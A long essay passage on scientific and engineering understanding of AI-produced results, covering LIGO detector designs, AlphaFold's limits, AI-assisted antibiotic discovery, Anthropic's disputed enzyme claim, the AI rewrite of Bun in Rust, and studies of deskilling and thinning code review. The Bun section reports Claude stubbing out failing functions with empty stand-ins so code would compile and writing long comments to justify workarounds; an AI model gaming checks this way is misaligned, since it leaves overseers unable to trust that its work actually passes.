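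The American observatory LIGO splits a laser beam, sends each half down a four-kilometre arm, and recombines them. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by much less than the width of a proton, which slightly changes the brightness of the recombined light. The light itself makes this change harder to measure, because its photons arrive irregularly and push the mirrors about. A stronger laser reduces the error from irregular arrival but disturbs the mirrors more.

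Krenn and his colleagues began with a large grid of possible mirrors, beam splitters, lasers and other parts. The computer could gradually adjust the properties of each part, such as how much light a mirror reflects. Reducing a mirror's reflectivity to zero effectively removed it, so the same adjustments could also add and remove parts. The computer optimized the designs for sensitivity to a chosen kind of event, such as a supernova or a merger of two black holes. The search produced more than 50 designs that, in simulation and under realistic constraints, outperformed the plans for the next generation of detectors. The physicists published them as a "Detector Zoo", where others can look for new techniques.

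The first designs were too complicated for anyone to follow. Even after Adhikari and his colleagues had learned to simplify them, they needed months to understand one of the tricks. The computer had added a ring about three kilometres long, in which light from the main instrument circulates before it reaches the sensor. They eventually concluded that the ring probably used ideas for reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier and that nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimated that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive if its builders had known of the trick. A detector's range is proportional to its sensitivity, and the volume of space it covers grows with the cube of its range, so LIGO would have covered a third to a half more space.

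Physicists who recognize the principle also know what to worry about. The simulator includes only the noise and imperfections that somebody wrote into it, and a search can exploit a gap in a simulator as easily as Thompson's search exploited stray effects on his chip. Knowing that the gain depends on light going round a ring lets a physicist do two things she couldn't do with only the blueprint and its score: ask how much light real mirrors would lose on each trip, and consider adding a ring to a detector that the computer never examined.

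### Programs that write out the general rule

Adhikari's team had to work out the principle from a finished design, whereas Sören Arlt, Krenn and colleagues looked for a way to have the computer produce it directly. They worked in quantum optics, where computers had already found many experiments that produce a particular quantum state of several photons, but researchers can seldom work out from a design for four photons how to build the version for forty.

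Physicists trained a language model to read the first three states in a family of quantum states and write a short Python program that produces an experiment for a state of any size in that family. They could make training examples easily by generating programs at random, running them, and recording the resulting states. They can run a program the model writes for sizes the model never saw, and a program that only stores the three examples will fail on the fourth. The model doesn't succeed with every family, but it found previously unknown rules, including some for states studied in condensed-matter physics.

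GHZ states, for which physicists already knew a rule, show what people can learn from such a program. When experimenters measure whether the photons in a GHZ state are polarized horizontally or vertically, they get the same result for every photon. They can make a GHZ state from sources that each send a pair of photons to two detectors, one photon to each. They keep only the runs in which every detector receives exactly one photon, and they arrange the sources so that nothing records which ones fired.

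The four-photon setup has a detector at each corner of a square and a source on each side. Two sources must fire and together reach all four corners, so either the top and bottom sources fire or the left and right ones do. If the top and bottom sources emit horizontally polarized photons and the left and right ones emit vertically polarized photons, the result is a GHZ state. A hexagon with sides that alternate in the same way works for six photons. The program for any even number of photons needs only a few lines to place the detectors in a ring, join each to the next, and alternate the polarization.

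Somebody who reads this can build the version for forty photons, and if they also see why it works, they can answer questions the program doesn't address. For example, they can work out what happens if they add a source between opposite corners of the hexagon. The four remaining corners form two neighbouring pairs, which two of the original sources can supply. This gives a third way to reach all six detectors, and because those two sources emit different polarizations, it adds an unwanted mixture. Adding a source across the diagonal of the square does no harm, because no source joins the other two corners.

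### When passing the tests is enough

David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone in *AI's black box problem* that reproducibility matters more to him than interpretability. Doctors take a similar view when they prescribe a medicine whose mechanism nobody knows. Much of engineering practice supports his view. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that chip companies are adopting AI where problems are well structured and results can be evaluated reliably.

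ArchAgent, an AI system that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, helped to develop, took two days to find a rule for deciding which data a processor should discard from its fast memory. The rule beat the previous best by 5.3 percent on records of Google's workloads. Engineers have little need to know why, because a poor rule makes programs run more slowly but doesn't change their answers. If the workload changes and the rule no longer suits it, anyone can measure the slowdown and go back to the old rule.

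The radio chips are nearly as safe to use without an explanation of how they work as with one. A manufacturer can measure each amplifier before selling it, and the specification limits the temperatures and voltages at which it will operate. Tests are enough here because they cover those conditions and because a bad chip costs little to throw away.

Thompson's circuit worked reproducibly in its original corner of its own chip at about 31°C. Reproducing a result means getting it again with some things changed, and somebody has to decide which things. Thompson planned to vary more of them by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only robust circuits would survive. This plan is sensible and doesn't require anyone to understand how the circuits work. But he conceded that no search could cover every combination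 of conditions, and a five-second test can't reproduce some of them, such as ten years of wear. An explanation reduces the number of conditions that need testing. Once engineers knew that every cycle reset the circuit, they could stop worrying about one kind of long-term failure without waiting to see whether it happened.

Nobody can run the decisive test of a detector until it is built. Its builders would have to pay for a three-kilometre ring based on a simulation, and if they didn't know what the ring was for, they couldn't tell which of the simulator's assumptions to check first.

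## Protein structures and drugs whose mechanism comes later, if at all

Biologists can usually test a machine's prediction without building anything as expensive as a three-kilometre optical ring. But they have no simulator as dependable as the one engineers use to work out what an odd-looking radio chip will do, because nobody can reliably calculate from the laws of physics how a large molecule will behave in a living cell. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, avoids part of this problem but does not solve it.

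### A shape without the folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. That shape largely determines what the protein does, and measuring it in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the backbone of the chain, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein. The next best entry's error was 2.8 ångströms. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

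AlphaFold takes much of its information from evolution. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 20 touches a negatively charged one at position 75. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may lose its shape unless the other charge reverses too. The two positions therefore tend to change together across related species, and a program that compares thousands of related sequences can infer that they are close together in the folded protein. AlphaFold's network combines this kind of evidence with patterns from the structures it trained on, then outputs a position for every atom and a confidence score for every amino acid.

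A predicted protein structure doesn't show how the chain folds into that shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take some 10²⁷ years, yet many small proteins fold in less than a second, so they must follow some route. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) compared the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs produce with experimental data on folding. The programs predicted the folding route less well than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length.

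AlphaFold may still have learned something about why the final shape is stable. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) gave it candidate shapes without the evolutionary data and found that it could tell accurate ones from inaccurate ones. They concluded that it had learned an approximate energy function, a measure of how stable a chain is in a given shape. But that function is spread over millions of numbers in the network, and a biochemist can't read it from them.

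### Where the predictions go wrong

Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with the raw data from X-ray experiments. Even where the program's confidence was highest, its errors were about twice those of good experimental structures, and about a tenth of these predictions had substantial errors. A drug designer who needs to know exactly where a side chain sits would still want an experimental structure.

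Some proteins switch between two stable shapes. Chakravarty and Porter (2022) tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins known to do this, and 94 percent of its predictions matched one known shape but not the other. Its confidence scores were moderate or high for most of the parts that switch, so they gave little indication that a shape was missing.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) ran something closer to a test of understanding. They used AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, which also predicts how proteins bind other molecules. They took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, and replaced the amino acids that hold it in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which has almost nothing to hold it with. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs still placed the ATP in the same pocket. They also tended to place it there when the researchers filled the pocket with bulky amino acids instead.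 A biochemistry student could tell without calculating that the ATP would no longer fit, which is the sort of judgement de Regt's criterion requires.

### What biologists learned by using it

Biologists can still learn a great deal with AlphaFold. Before a sperm can fuse with an egg, proteins on the two cells have to stick together. Biologists already knew that fertilization requires several sperm proteins, including Izumo1 and Spaca6, but not how they worked together. Deneke and colleagues (2024) used a version of AlphaFold to look for sperm proteins that would fit together. It predicted that Izumo1 and Spaca6 form a complex with Tmem81, a protein nobody had connected with them.

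The group then removed the gene for Tmem81 from zebrafish and mice, and the males were infertile. In fish, the trio forms a site that an egg protein called Bouncer can bind. Biologists can now explain why losing any one of the three prevents fertilization, and look for the trio in other animals. They got this explanation from a program whose workings they can't explain, but the experiments support it independently.

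AlphaFold has also helped biologists trace how proteins evolved. They normally find an enzyme's relatives by searching for similar sequences, but over a very long time a sequence can change almost beyond recognition while the protein's shape stays similar. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, and her colleagues searched by shape. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, combining AlphaFold 2 structures with older tools was key to finding unknown enzymes of the Cas13 family and tracing the family's origin. Peter Yoon, the first author on that work, later moved to Anthropic, where he led the enzyme search described below.

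### Reading biology out of a model

A more direct approach is to look inside a model for biology it has learned. Simon and Zou did this in *InterPLM* (2025) with ESM-2, a protein language model that learns by filling in hidden amino acids, much as a text model learns to predict words. A layer of the small version they studied produces 320 numbers for each amino acid. Most of these numbers mean nothing on their own, because the network mixes many concepts into each one.

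Simon and Zou separated the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list *x* of 320 numbers as a list *f* of 10,240 numbers and then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*. Training makes

|*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ|*f*ᵢ|

as small as possible, where *x̂* is the rebuilt list. The first term penalizes bad rebuilding, and the second penalizes using many entries of *f* at once, with *λ* setting how heavily. The network therefore ends up describing each amino acid with a few active entries, called features. The method differs from the one Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero in that nobody has to start with a chosen move and a rejected one.

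The researchers then checked which features became active on parts of proteins that biologists had already labelled. In one layer, as many as 2,548 features matched known concepts such as binding sites. One feature became active on the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes that break down certain molecules related to the building blocks of DNA. It was also strongly active on a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot, a standard database. Another database did list the pattern there, which confirmed that the Swiss-Prot label was missing. However, biologists had known about the Nudix box for decades, and the confirmation involved no laboratory experiment.

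Genome models have given similar results. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its collaborators released Evo 2, which learned to predict the next letter of DNA. One of its features is active on DNA that viruses have left in bacterial genomes and on CRISPR spacers, the snippets bacteria keep from viruses that attacked them. Biologists had already linked spacers to viruses in 2005.

A finding reported in January 2026 has a stronger claim to being new. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, examined Pleiades, a model from the start-up Prima Mente for detecting signs of Alzheimer's disease in loose DNA from blood. Goodfire found that Pleiades relied heavily on the lengths of the DNA fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths for diagnosis, but Goodfire said nobody had reported them as a marker for Alzheimer's. A simpler test based on this finding also worked on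 a separate group of patients. That supports the correlation but doesn't explain why the disease would change the lengths, which would take laboratory work to find out.

These methods are best at recovering what people already know, partly because researchers identify a feature by matching it to existing labels. A feature that matches no label might be a discovery or noise, and researchers have to form a hypothesis about it before they can run an experiment to find out which.

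### Halicin and enterololin

To find new antibiotics, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, tested 2,335 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and found that 120 stopped it growing. They trained a neural network on the results, used it to score about 6,000 other molecules, many of them drugs or former drug candidates, and tested 99 of the most promising. Fifty-one of these stopped the bacterium growing, a success rate of over 50 percent, compared with about 5 percent in the first round. One of them, which they named halicin, was a failed diabetes drug whose structure differed from those of known antibiotics. It cured infections in mice.

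The network gave halicin a score but did not identify its mechanism. Researchers usually find a drug's mechanism by growing bacteria with it until some become resistant, then reading their DNA to see which gene has changed. This method failed for halicin because *E. coli* developed no resistance in thirty days. The team instead looked at which genes the bacteria switched on and off, and the pattern suggested that halicin interfered with the cell membrane.

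Bacteria pump protons out through their cell membrane and get energy when the protons flow back, driven by differences in voltage and acidity. The team used a dye that leaks out of the membrane and glows brighter when the voltage collapses. When the acidity difference collapses, the cell compensates with more voltage and takes up more dye, and the glow dims. Halicin dimmed the glow, indicating that it disrupts the acidity difference. People had worked out this mechanism with ordinary bacteriology by the time the paper appeared, but they still couldn't say which features of the molecule the network had relied on.

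Stokes's team at McMaster University in Canada found enterololin in 2025 without AI, by screening 10,747 molecules in the laboratory, and then used AI to propose how it works. Enterololin attacks *E. coli* and its close relatives but spares most other gut bacteria, which could make it useful in Crohn's disease. The team treated infected mice with enterololin and a second compound that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate.

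To find the compound's mechanism, the researchers used DiffDock, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that predicts where a small molecule will bind to a protein. Within minutes, it predicted that the compound binds to LolCDE, a group of proteins that lifts newly made lipoproteins off the inner membrane so that the cell can carry them to the outer one. If LolCDE fails, lipoproteins build up in the inner membrane and the cell dies.

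That was only a guess, and the failures of AlphaFold 3 are a reason not to trust such a guess alone. The team tested it in three ways:

- They grew resistant bacteria and read their DNA. Most of the mutations were in the genes for LolCDE.
- They measured which genes the bacteria switched on and off in response to the drug, and the changes pointed to lipoprotein transport.
- They used a form of CRISPR to make bacteria produce less LolCDE, and found effects consistent with the same target.

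The team went from active compound to confirmed mechanism in about six months, while Stokes says such work often takes eighteen months to two years. It is hard to say how much of that time DiffDock saved, because the resistant bacteria would have pointed to LolCDE without it. Chemists also knew of other molecules that block LolCDE, and the team compared chemical structures as well as using the model. But with a good first guess, the team knew which experiments to do next, and that can save months even if they would eventually have done the same ones.

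The result is useful even to people who will never run DiffDock. If enterololin stopped working, a hospital laboratory would know which genes to sequence first. A chemist who wants to improve the drug knows which protein it has to bind.

### Anthropic's enzyme claim

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists" in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. The discovery concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists look for new kinds with programs that sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so the programs miss any feature nobody thought to include. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that experts can notice such oddities but can't read billions of sequences.

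*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours going through more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picking out about 3,500 candidates and narrowing those to 20. One agent, reading raw DNA from viruses that infect bacteria, noticed a repeating pattern beside one of the genes. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for an earlier description. The system, which Anthropic named ART, has a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene of unknown function and an array of units about 200 DNA letters long.

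Yoon and colleagues also traced Claude's recognition of the pattern to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This helps explain how Claude spotted the array, but not what the array does for the virus. Their laboratory tests showed that the array produces a series of separate short RNAs during infection. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told Scripps News (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*) that the results were very interesting but did not "provide a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening".

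People already understood part of it. A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had described such an enzyme in a giant virus called MarsHill, along with the non-coding region beside it, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the enzyme was known and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the array and the extra protein.

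Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputes even that. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that his group had found the same sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons", but had not published them. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that the group had identified the related RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Anthropic says its AI found by itself.

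Mestre had shared drafts of his thesis with Claude, which led to press coverage of his complaint in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) and elsewhere. He says he cannot show that Anthropic used the drafts. The company replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre thinks it more likely that Anthropic's biologists steered the search with more prior knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also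 said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. So specialists were probably close to this finding even without Claude.

If Mestre is right, his group also understood more than the preprint explains. Anthropic had said that ART's function was unknown, but Mestre says the systems are retrons, in which the enzyme uses a non-coding RNA as a template for making DNA, and that the array lets the virus make large amounts of it. He also says ART looks nothing like CRISPR, which would make Anthropic's comparison a poor guide to what ART does. His group in Copenhagen may have understood ART for years, but until it publishes, other biologists can't check this explanation or build on it.

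In November, Ginkgo, which runs experiments for customers in an automated laboratory, tested the enzymes. Omics! Omics!'s *Anyone, Anywhere Can Be An Experimental Biochemist* (2026) reports that several of them copy RNA into DNA, and that they are active on their own arrays. The blog's author, Keith Robison, works for Ginkgo and was advertising its service, but another laboratory could repeat the test, which cost $14,000 at catalogue prices. The test shows only whether the enzymes work in a test tube, and it is still not known what the virus gains from them.

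Robison's main point was that anyone could have ordered the experiment, with "no lab expertise required". That would let many more people check predictions like Claude's, though a customer without lab experience may not notice when an experiment has gone wrong.

### Using a drug before anyone can explain it

Biologists can wait for ART's explanation, since nobody's treatment depends on it yet. But delaying a drug that works until someone can explain it harms the patients who need it. Surgeons began using ether in 1846, and researchers still have no complete account of how general anaesthetics remove consciousness. If surgeons had waited for one, patients would still be having operations without general anaesthesia.

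Lithium is an even stronger example, because its discoverer's reasoning was wrong. John Cade, an Australian psychiatrist, suspected that a toxin in urine caused mania. While testing this idea, he injected guinea pigs with lithium compounds and noticed that they became calm, perhaps only because the lithium made them ill. In 1949 he reported that lithium had helped ten patients with mania. Later trials confirmed the benefit, and lithium remains one of the best treatments for bipolar disorder, although psychiatrists still disagree about how it works.

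Trusting a good explanation in place of a trial can also kill patients. After a heart attack, irregular beats are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress them. When researchers later compared two of these drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients, 63 people died on the drugs and 26 on the placebo. An AI-designed drug that had passed a large trial would be a better choice than a drug with a convincing mechanism and no trial.

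A trial establishes a drug's effect only for the kinds of patients, dose, duration and accompanying medicines tested. In the late 1940s, some American heart patients on low-salt diets used lithium chloride in place of table salt, and several died of lithium poisoning. The kidneys treat lithium much like sodium, so when the body is short of sodium they retain both. A doctor who knows this can predict, without a separate trial of each, that dehydration and certain diuretics will also be dangerous for patients taking lithium. The doctor doesn't need to know how lithium affects mood to predict this, so researchers can make a drug much safer by explaining how the body handles it, even if its main effect remains unexplained.

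Bacteria evolve, so an antibiotic can stop working even if doctors use it exactly as in the trial. In the laboratory, roughly one *E. coli* cell in ten million to a hundred million resisted enterololin, and a serious infection can contain far more cells than that. Even if a trial showed that the drug cures patients, doctors would need to keep testing bacteria from new patients to know whether it still works. Because Stokes's team found the drug's target, doctors could look for mutations in the LolCDE genes before the treatment begins to fail.

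## AI-written software and the skills of those who rely on it

Software is much easier to test than a drug, because a company can run a program a million times overnight without hurting anyone. That makes it tempting to accept code that nobody has read in full. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner merged about a million new lines of code, nearly all written by AI, into Bun. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has over 22 million downloads a month.

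### A million lines in eleven days

Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, in about a year, in a programming language called Zig. In Zig, programmers must release each piece of memory themselves once the program has finished with it. Forgetting to release memory makes the program use more and more of it, and releasing the same piece twice may crash the program. Bun had many bugs of this kind. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs.

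In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. He did it in 11 days with Anthropic's Claude, using about $165,000 of computing at public prices. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the project looking good.

He first spent three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others, told to assume the code was wrong, looked for faults, and another applied the corrections.

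Bun's tests are written in a different language from Bun itself, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. He merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he checked by hand that the tests were running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

The merge added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner would have had to read more than 9,000 lines an hour, ten hours a day, to get through them all in 11 days. He read the guide, compared a lot of the old and new code side by side, and spent most of his time watching how the copies of Claude worked. When he asked for code that would compile, Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Someone who didn't know what those functions were for might have been pleased to see the errors disappear. Claude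 also wrote suspiciously long comments to explain its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later this had stopped.

### What the tests missed

Sumner counts 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the old code added a file to a list as part of checking a condition. Zig runs such a check in every build, but the Rust check that Claude chose runs only in the build developers use for debugging. In the build users received, the file was never added to the list, so a feature that refreshes web pages while a developer edits them failed in certain projects. Comparing the two versions line by line is a poor way to catch this kind of error,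 because both lines look right.

Reading the code would have helped with another regression. Claude had used a value of 64 where the old code used 2,048, with a comment saying it was a placeholder. This reduced the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why, if the tests are good enough to catch the faults in a million unreviewed lines of code, they hadn't caught the bugs that made Sumner give up on Zig. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Sumner, but the question is fair. The tests can show that the new program does what the old one did in the cases they cover, but not that the old one was right. Claude copied at least one old mistake into the new program.

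Most of the evidence that the new version is better comes from elsewhere. Rust's compiler rules out some kinds of error in most of the code, although about 4 percent of it is in blocks where the programmer has switched off some of those protections. Sumner found that after building the same project 2,000 times, the last Zig version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the Rust version 609. When the database company Prisma used the old version, its pool of database connections stopped working after a pause. An engineer there told Sumner that the Rust version handled the same failure perfectly.

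By July Anthropic was already shipping the new code to customers. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. On August 20, Jarred, Ciro and colleagues announced the first official Rust release (*Bun 1.4*, 2026). On September 5, Dylan listed fixes for two more regressions and several crashes (*Bun v1.4.2*, 2026). Both regressions first appeared in version 1.4.1, and he doesn't attribute them to the translation. Such lists include only faults that somebody noticed, so they don't show how many remain.

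The Bun team seems to have kept its understanding of the program. Sumner had Claude translate the code almost line for line, partly so that anyone who understood the Zig version would understand the Rust one. In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely warns that a project like this needs a very robust set of tests and an engineer who knows the code very well, both of which Bun had. The rewrite is good evidence of what an expert can do with AI, but it doesn't show how people become experts if AI writes the code from the start.

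### Learning a new library with AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on this with 52 programmers. All used Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes them as mostly junior, although 29 of the 52 had been coding for seven years or more.

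Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and retrieving records while handling missing ones. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions to both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, covered finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

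The participants with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. (Shen and Tamkin call this 17 percent, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15.) They weren't significantly faster, although all of them finished, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors, which is the skill a person checking AI-written code needs most. This is probably because people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to work out the causes themselves.

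Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted them into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
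| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the people without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33 percent. The two people with the best scores had the assistant write the code and then asked about it, so having it write the code didn't by itself prevent learning. The people who repeatedly asked it to fix errors were the slowest and learned the least.

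The table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores, because participants chose their own way of working. Someone who is curious or already good at programming may ask better questions and would also do well on a quiz without any assistant. The groups are also tiny. The randomized comparison is stronger evidence, but it covers about an hour with a chatbot that is old by 2026 standards. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, which can write a whole program without the user having to stop and write a question, but they didn't test this.

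In two of the early trial runs, between a quarter and a third of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings.

### Trials that disagree

Other trials have found the opposite. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 participants access to an AI assistant. Access raised their later scores on a supervised test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to lift an average participant above about 61 percent of the comparison group, and most of the gain remained a week later. The review also cites a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate work but lowered their later unaided scores by about 0.42 standard deviations. This would put an average participant above only about 34 percent of the comparison group.

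How people used the assistants helps reconcile the two results. Contractor and Reyes found gains mainly among people who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In the larger set of trials, the harm fell mainly on people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Both patterns fit Shen and Tamkin's groups well, but in all three cases people chose for themselves how to use the AI.

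Bastani and colleagues avoided that problem in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) by randomly assigning different kinds of assistant to nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than students with none, and students with a version that gave teacher-designed hints did 127 percent better. On a later exam without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 percent worse than students who had practised without a chatbot, while the group with hints scored about the same as them. Withholding answers largely prevented the harm, but the gains during practice didn't carry over to the exam.

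### Feeling that one understands

The students who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that scientists could make the same mistake and described three forms of it.

People have an illusion of explanatory depth when they believe they understand something more deeply than they do. The idea comes from experiments in 2002 in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out an explanation. Messeri and Crockett argue that AI makes this illusion more likely because people easily confuse what they know with what they can get from a source they trust. A programmer whose assistant can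 explain any function on request may feel that she understands the whole program.

Researchers have an illusion of exploratory breadth when they believe they are considering every possible hypothesis but are considering only those their AI tools can test. A software team can make a similar mistake by treating a million passed checks as a search for every fault. Those checks didn't cover the regressions in Bun. Finally, people have an illusion of objectivity when they treat an AI system as having no standpoint of its own. Sumner's reviewers had separate instructions and didn't see the translator's reasoning, which was a sensible precaution, but they were copies of the same model and may have shared its blind spots.

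Messeri and Crockett made an argument about what could happen in science but ran no new experiment. Fernandes and colleagues later measured something close to it in *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2025). They had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The experiment measured how well people judge the answers they submit, which is not quite the same as how well they judge their own understanding.

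Shen and Tamkin's participants judged their own learning more accurately. Those who had used AI rated their learning lower than the others did, and they had in fact learned less. They found the coding tasks easier than the people without AI did, but found the quiz about as hard. Taking a quiz may help people avoid overestimating their learning, since participants gave these ratings after struggling through one, but most working programmers never take one.

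### A company that doubled its output

In code review at most companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague can read it, comment on it and approve it before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

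The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90 percent of them. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so nobody can be sure how much of the increase it caused. In their more cautious estimate, He and colleagues associate AI use with a 46 percent rise.

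The company also had more developers, so its total output tripled, but the number of people reviewing grew by only half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Approvals without a written comment stayed at about half of pull requests.

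For every 100 pull requests in the early period, roughly 39 had a comment from a human reviewer and 11 had no human review. By the end, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 in the early period, of which 65 had a human comment and 99 had no human review. People were therefore commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number without human review had grown about ninefold.

This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and within two weeks of an AI-written change, they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain.

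They also didn't test what the developers understood. Code review spreads knowledge of a program as well as catching mistakes, because a reviewer has to work out what a colleague's change is for. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have understood it perfectly or hardly looked at it. If AI wrote the change and the developer who submitted it didn't study it either, nobody at the company may know how it works.

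There are signs of the same thing among organizations that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 of them. By the end of the period, 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes without such traces, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with them. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who submits the changes than with AI itself. However, the review rate for fleet operators, a group of heavily automated contributors, fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

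### Colonoscopies with the software switched off

People who skip reviews may still be able to do them. To find out whether professionals lose a skill, researchers have to watch them work without AI, and the best-known attempt comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers, so hospitals track that share.

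In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at colonoscopies done without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance alone, but its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

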